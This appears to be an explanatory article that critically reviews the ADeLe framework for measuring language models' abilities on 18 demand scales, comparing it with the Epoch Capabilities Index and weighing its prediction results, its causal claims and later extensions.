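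This illustrates the difference between performance and ability well, but copies of an item always have the same success rate as the original, while new items with the same rating may not. The success rate at level 5 is the most likely to change, because that level includes everything from 5 upwards. A benchmark with much harder items at the top would lower Llama's success rate at level 5, and therefore its estimated ability.

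Zhou and colleagues illustrate prediction with a system that has just four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and an item that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0 of them. The item demands level 4 of the second ability and the system has only level 2, so they predict failure and can use the profile to explain it. If the item demanded only level 1 of that ability, the system would probably succeed.

The predicted chance of failure depends on how one combines the scales. If every curve has a steepness of 1, the separate chances of success are 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The lowest, 0.12, fits the prediction of failure. But in the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues suggest treating the overall chance as roughly the geometric mean of the separate ones. With no allowance for guessing, that gives 0.52 here, about an even chance of success. For most of their predictions, they instead train an assessor,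 a separate model that learns from a system's past results how much each demand matters.

Zhou and colleagues formally define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, because this can never be negative. The area almost equals the level at which a system solves half the items if the system is strong, but can be well above that level if it is weak. For example, a system whose curve crosses 50 per cent at level 0 with a steepness of 0.5 has an ability of about 1.4, although it would solve only a third of the items at level 1.4.

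Zhou and colleagues also add an artificial point to every curve, with a success rate of zero at level 20, and give it half the weight in the fit. This makes little difference to Llama, which already fails most items at level 5, but it can make a large difference to a stronger system. Suppose a system solves 85, 84, 83 and 82 per cent of the items at levels 2 to 5. A curve fitted to those figures alone would not fall to 50 per cent until about level 26, but with the added point it does so well before level 20. Any ability score above 5 is an extrapolation that may partly reflect the added point. They accept that the scales need extending, and propose a second rubric that would sort the 5+ items into levels from 5 to 10+.

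### One system at a time or many together

Zhou and colleagues call their estimates "non-populational" because each one uses the results of a single system. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, instead combines many models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale, even though few models have been tested on all the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which applies item response theory to whole benchmarks and estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability together.

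As a simplified example, suppose a model's expected score is σ(ability − difficulty). Model X scores 73 per cent on benchmark A and 50 per cent on benchmark B, so B must be 1 unit harder than A. Model Y has taken only B, and scores 73 per cent. Y is therefore 1 unit more able than X, and should score about 88 per cent on A. Real scores never fit perfectly, so the method finds the abilities and difficulties that fit best overall.

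According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, Epoch sets its scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so a model halfway between them in ability gets 140. This keeps the scale from drifting as stronger models arrive, but the other models' numbers can still change when Epoch adds new results. If a single ability explained all the benchmark scores, new results would only make the estimates more precise. The worse that assumption fits, the more the numbers depend on which models and benchmarks are included.

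Zhou and colleagues' evidence of instability comes from two factor analyses of LLM benchmark scores. One found three factors, and the other, a few months later, found only one. Zhou and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the studies sampled different models. This is a good argument against deriving a list of AI abilities from whichever models happen to be available. It is a weaker argument against the Epoch index, which only ranks models on one scale.

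ADeLe's scales are absolute in the useful sense that testing a new AI system does not change the results of earlier ones. They still depend on a human population, because the definition of a level refers to how many people can solve an item. That population is at least a more stable reference than the latest set of AI models.

The claim that the levels form a ratio scale is harder to accept. On a ratio scale, such as length, 6 is twice as much as 3. Zhou and colleagues justify the claim in the preprint by saying that the log odds of success (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) halve when the level doubles. Their own curves do not follow this rule. With an ability of 4 and a steepness of 1, the log odds at level l are 4 − l, so they fall from 3 to 2 between levels 1 and 2, and from 2 to 0 between levels 2 and 4. If the log odds did halve with each doubling,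 they would never reach zero, so the chance of success would never fall to 50 per cent, the point ADeLe uses to measure ability.

Human success rates do not justify the claim either. By the rule of thumb, everyone can solve an item of level 1, one person in 10 an item of level 2, and one in 1,000 an item of level 4. Level 4 is three factors of ten away from universal success and level 2 is one, so the ratio is three, not two. At best, equal differences between levels mean the same thing all along the scale, and the umbrella and Sally-Anne examples cast doubt even on that. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues note a similar dispute about IRT, where some researchers argue that stretching or squeezing the scale gives an equally valid one. ADeLe does not need ratios to compare a system's abilities with an item's demands, but its scales must be comparable with one another, because it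 leaves an item out of the curve for one demand whenever the item has a higher level on another.

The Epoch index and ADeLe mostly serve different purposes. The index needs only benchmark scores, so it is convenient for comparing many models and tracking progress over time, but it cannot show why a model failed or whether it will solve a new item. ADeLe can address both questions, but it requires running each system on thousands of rated items. Kyllonen can therefore consistently support both ADeLe and adaptive tests calibrated on AI models. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an adaptive test could even use ADeLe's demand levels to choose its questions, if it accounted for all 18 demands.

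Item response theory (IRT) and ADeLe differ on what an ability score should mean. An IRT score places a system relative to the others tested, while an ADeLe score is supposed to describe what the system can do, on a scale that also applies to people. To make the comparison with people reliable, someone would have to give the items to a large sample of people and adjust the levels based on the results, as testing organisations like ETS do when they try out new questions.

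## What the ADeLe experiments found and how others responded, 2025 to 2026

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on the 16,108 rated items. Six were OpenAI models, five were Meta's Llama models, and four were small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Scores on the whole set ranged from 10 per cent for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84 per cent for its o1. The set leans towards academic knowledge. About a third of the items come from MMLU-Pro, a collection of multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics, according to the task list on the project's page, Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

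### What the benchmarks demand

A good test of an ability has items at many levels of that ability and requires little else. Many of the 20 benchmarks do not meet this standard. The designers of the Civil Service Examination benchmark present it as a test of logical reasoning, but its items also require a good deal of almost everything except spatial reasoning and verbal expression. A model that reasons well may therefore do badly on it because it lacks the knowledge. TimeQA, which has questions about what was true at a given time, covers only a narrow range of low levels, so it cannot show which of two strong models is better. However, ADeLe has no scale for reasoning about time, so Zhou and colleagues can judge TimeQA only by related abilities such as logic.

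*ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It* (2026), a blog post by the ADeLe team, gives 14 benchmarks a validity percentage. This appears to be the number of abilities that a benchmark is both claimed and found to test, divided by the number that it is either claimed or found to test. SciBench, a set of science problems, scores highest at 40 per cent, and nine of the 14 score zero. The post does not explain how the team decides that a benchmark measures an ability, so a zero may be less serious than it sounds. For example, a benchmark whose items all demand moderate logic might not be counted as measuring logic simply because the items' levels are too similar.

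The demand profiles are more useful for explaining why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues rated a dozen benchmarks that others had used as evidence on either side. The grade-school problems in GSM8K demand little reasoning, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence that a model can reason. GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions that developers often cite as a test of reasoning, mostly demands knowledge. Its harder subset demands more knowledge and, if anything, slightly less reasoning.

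The profiles explain the size of a difference less well. A distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on the easy part of OlymMATH, an olympiad mathematics benchmark, and 13 per cent on the hard part. Zhou and colleagues attribute the fall to the hard part's larger share of problems at level 4 in reasoning, which is close to this model's ability. On ADeLe's logistic curve, a fall that large over one full level requires a steepness of about 2.4, and the two parts appear to differ by less than one level on average, which would require a still steeper curve. By comparison, Llama-3.1-405B's natural science curve has a steepness of only about 0.6. Other demands that are also higher in the hard part, such as metacognition, probably account for some of the fall.

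### How the models' abilities differ

Knowledge scores depend mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as o1, are clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and mind modelling. Zhou and colleagues found these advantages even in a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. However, the distilled models have lower knowledge scores, and the smaller ones can be poor at spatio-physical reasoning. The two largest Llama models have similar abilities, as do the two largest DeepSeek models, which suggests that increasing size alone brings diminishing returns.

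These patterns are plausible, but the comparisons do not isolate their causes. The distilled models, for instance, were based on Qwen rather than Llama, so they differ from the Llama models in more than step-by-step reasoning. Testing the same model with and without such reasoning would better isolate its effect.

AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* highlights a surprising gain in understanding what a user is really asking. The evidence for any social gain is thin, because only 343 items count towards the mind-modelling estimate and just 13 of them are at level 5. With 13 items, a success rate near one half has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

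Some of these items may not test social understanding at all. In one, which both the human raters and GPT-4o put at level 5, gossip will harm a celebrity whether she denies it or stays silent, and the task is to choose which of four statements must then be true. This is largely a logic puzzle, so a model could do better on it by improving at logic. By ADeLe's definition of level 5, it could take a sample of 100,000 people to be 95 per cent sure of including one who can solve it, which is not credible.

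### Predicting success and failure

Zhou and colleagues trained three assessors for each model to predict which items the model would solve. The first is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and it uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability. The second is a random forest that uses word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the item's words. The third is a small Llama model that they fine-tuned, or trained further, to predict success from the item's text.

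Zhou and colleagues scored the assessors on AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the probability that an assessor gives a higher chance of success to a random item the model solved than to a random item it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, so 0 is perfect. The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. For familiar tasks, the assessors had trained on other items from the same tasks. For the other two rows, the researchers withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training.

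| AUROC (calibration error) | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

These are the preprint's figures. The AUROCs for demand levels in the *Nature* version differ by no more than 0.001.

On familiar tasks, the demand levels rank items no better than the fine-tuned Llama does, but once the items have ratings, training takes 4 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The demand levels have a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where embeddings do worse than chance, presumably because words that go with success in one benchmark go with failure in another.

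On new benchmarks, demand levels predict the success of reasoning models less well than the averages suggest. For GPT-4o, the AUROC from demand levels falls from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, where the fine-tuned Llama scores 0.74. For o1, it falls from 0.85 to 0.71, almost the same as the fine-tuned Llama's 0.70. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of very hard items and the limited range of demands in the training data. Today's leading models also reason step by step, so the o1 result is probably a better guide to how well the method would work on them.

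A low calibration error on familiar tasks means little on its own, because an assessor could achieve one by giving every item the model's average success rate, which would yield an AUROC of only 0.5. Good calibration is harder to achieve on new benchmarks, where predictions for o1 based on demand levels had an error of 0.015, compared with 0.095 for the fine-tuned Llama. Demand levels could therefore help someone estimate what share of a large, mixed batch of items o1 will solve, although they are much less reliable for predicting which ones.

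Suppose o1 attempts 1,000 new items and fails 157 of them, the same rate as on ADeLe. If the assessor's scores for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.71 means that screening out half the failures also discards about 180 correct answers. The error rate among the remaining items falls from 16 to 11 per cent. That helps decide which answers a person should check, but is far from enough to guarantee safety.

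Microsoft nevertheless advertises about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The figure seems to come from the two models' AUROCs on familiar tasks, which are 0.88 and 0.87. AUROC is not the same as accuracy, and on new tasks the AUROCs are 0.85 and 0.84.

The main assessor learns directly from a model's past results and never uses its ability profile, although Microsoft also describes the prediction as a comparison between that profile and a task's demands. Zhou and colleagues tested this comparison separately, using a fixed formula to combine the gaps between abilities and demands. The best version had an AUROC of 0.76 and a calibration error of 0.11, apparently on the same items used to produce the profiles. The profiles therefore have predictive power, but the headline results don't show how much.

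### How many abilities the results support

Kyllonen reported the objection that the CHC model has too many abilities and puts too little emphasis on the general factor. ADeLe faces the same objection. Zhou and colleagues tested the assessor with only the six most important of its 19 inputs, including unguessability, which is not an ability. Its AUROC was then 0.81 on familiar tasks, 0.78 on new tasks and 0.74 on new benchmarks.

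They also tried a single input, GPT-4o's rating of a question's difficulty from 1 to 5, which gave AUROCs of 0.73, 0.70 and 0.70. On new benchmarks, this rating did about as well as the fine-tuned Llama and came within 0.05 of the full set of scales. Most of the predictive power on unfamiliar material seems to come from general difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues reply that the most useful scales depend on the models. Spatio-physical reasoning ranks fifth for the DeepSeek family but is not in the top ten for Llama, so a shorter list chosen for one family could fail for another. They could also have pointed out that their test favours the short list, because they chose the six inputs using results from all the benchmarks, including those they later withheld.

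Some of the scales also overlap. The scale for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction has a correlation above 0.8 with two others. Zhou and colleagues consider two scales distinct if someone could write an item that is high on one and low on the other, and they think existing benchmarks contain few such items. This is a reasonable definition of distinct demands, but it does not show that the corresponding abilities are distinct in language models, since a model that improves at one might always improve at the other.

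In response to studies that found only one to three factors in language models, the ADeLe team correctly points out that factor analysis can find only abilities on which the tested models differ. The team also argues that so few abilities would be inconsistent with the models' "jaggedness", their uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses. That conclusion does not follow, because if all the models had the same strengths and weaknesses, they would look jagged compared with people but might still differ from one another on only one factor.

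The team also says that the initial choice of abilities matters little as long as researchers then test which ones predict performance. This is a little overstated, because some lists do much worse. Bloom's taxonomy, which educators use to sort learning goals into six levels, reached an AUROC of only 0.66 on familiar tasks. The results support using several well-defined scales, but they do not establish that language models have these 18 abilities.

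### Causes and correlates

The preprint claims that ADeLe offers causal explanations, in which a model fails an item because the item demands more of some ability than the model has. To test this, researchers would need to change one demand while keeping the others constant. But ADeLe's items come from existing benchmarks, in which many demands rise together.

The most predictive input, the rating for calibrating knowns and unknowns (recognising the limits of one's knowledge), illustrates the problem. Multiple-choice questions normally give no credit for admitting ignorance, only for the right answer. GPT-4o may give this demand a high rating whenever a question looks hard, in which case the rating would reflect difficulty without explaining it.

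Atypicality, volume and unguessability alone give an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that guessing, memorisation and length strongly affect benchmark scores. Without these three inputs, the AUROC was still 0.83, so the other scales also contain plenty of information. This supports using the scales as predictors, but it does not show which demands cause failure.

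*The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, provides the closest thing to an experiment. They gave models puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, and made the puzzles larger step by step. Performance eventually collapsed, which Shojaee and colleagues took as evidence that the models could not really reason. Zhou and colleagues rated the puzzles and found that reasoning demands stayed at moderate levels, so they attribute the collapse mainly to volume. This is better causal evidence than a correlation across unrelated items because adding discs leaves the rules unchanged. But the ratings for attention and atypicality also vary widely among the puzzles, so volume may not be the only cause.

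An outside analysis, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* (2026), describes a case in which ADeLe would attribute a failure to the wrong ability. Suppose a model has an ability of 6 in formal sciences and 1 in natural sciences, and an item requires level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. The model will probably fail because its natural science ability is too low. ADeLe will count the failure against its formal science ability and leave the item out of its natural science estimate. The lab also points out that one ability can substitute for another. For example, a model might remember the distance between two villages instead of calculating it.

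GPT-4o's double role as rater and test-taker seems to be a smaller problem. Its results are the most predictable of the 15 models', which might mean that its ratings partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular. But when Zhou and colleagues used ratings from DeepSeek-V3 instead, GPT-4o's results were still the most predictable, with an AUROC of 0.88.

### Newer models and later versions

All 15 models are now well behind the best available. The Policy Lab analysed 21 models using scores from the ADeLe team, so its work extends the original results but does not independently check them. It combined the 18 scales into ten groups and plotted the leading models' scores against their release dates. The scores rose roughly in a straight line in nearly every group, and the best scores now exceed 5 in all ten. The analysis does not include Anthropic's Claude models.

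Scores above 5 are extrapolations. The Policy Lab notes that the strongest models' scores depend largely on how reliably they answer questions well below their limits. A model that makes fewer careless mistakes could therefore appear to have gained a whole level of ability. The lab expects its trends to hold under better methods, but the straight trend lines are weak evidence of how fast ability is growing beyond level 5.

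The lab also tried to compare language models with people. Peter Romero and colleagues have been trying to anchor the ADeLe levels to the world population, but the lab considered that extrapolation too fragile. It used only their data on the average success rates of 13- and 14-year-olds on 183 questions from TIMSS, an international school test. The lab defined a hypothetical student who solves every question that at least a fifth of the students solved, and no others. Language models overtook this hypothetical student in 2023 and 2024 in all seven groups of abilities that the lab could compare.

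No real student is that consistent, so the comparison is rough, but it is a step towards the human trials needed to check ADeLe's levels. For levels 4 and 5, adults with specialist training would have to take the harder items.

The project's page still offers version 1.0, which covers only text. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites other researchers to add levels, abilities and benchmarks, and the ADeLe team says the method can be extended to systems that handle images or control robots. Evaluating agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, would probably require new scales for abilities such as planning, which Zhou and colleagues dropped from the original list.

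*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the ADeLe rubrics in a study of propensities, meaning what an AI system tends to do rather than what it can do. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an ADeLe co-author singles out this kind of extension as promising for AI safety. The co-author acknowledges probably being biased in the method's favour.

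### Reception

*Nature* published the paper in volume 652. Much of the enthusiastic commentary comes from people and institutions that took part in the work, including Microsoft and the University of Cambridge. The Policy Lab's endorsement is more useful because it comes from outside and includes detailed criticism. The lab calls the framework promising and prefers it to the Epoch Capabilities Index in one respect: adding new models does not change the scores of old ones. A full replication, in which a separate group rated the items and ran the models itself, would provide stronger support.

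Others have used human abilities to test AI in different ways. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model to express progress towards artificial general intelligence as a percentage. In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed another list of abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI: A Cognitive Framework*. The ADeLe team considers DeepMind's proposal better grounded than Hendrycks's, but argues that neither can explain or predict performance as well as ADeLe because neither has general scales like ADeLe's. The team is judging rival frameworks, and it does not support this conclusion with a direct comparison. The frameworks also have different aims, since a summary of progress towards general intelligence need not predict how a system will answer a particular question.
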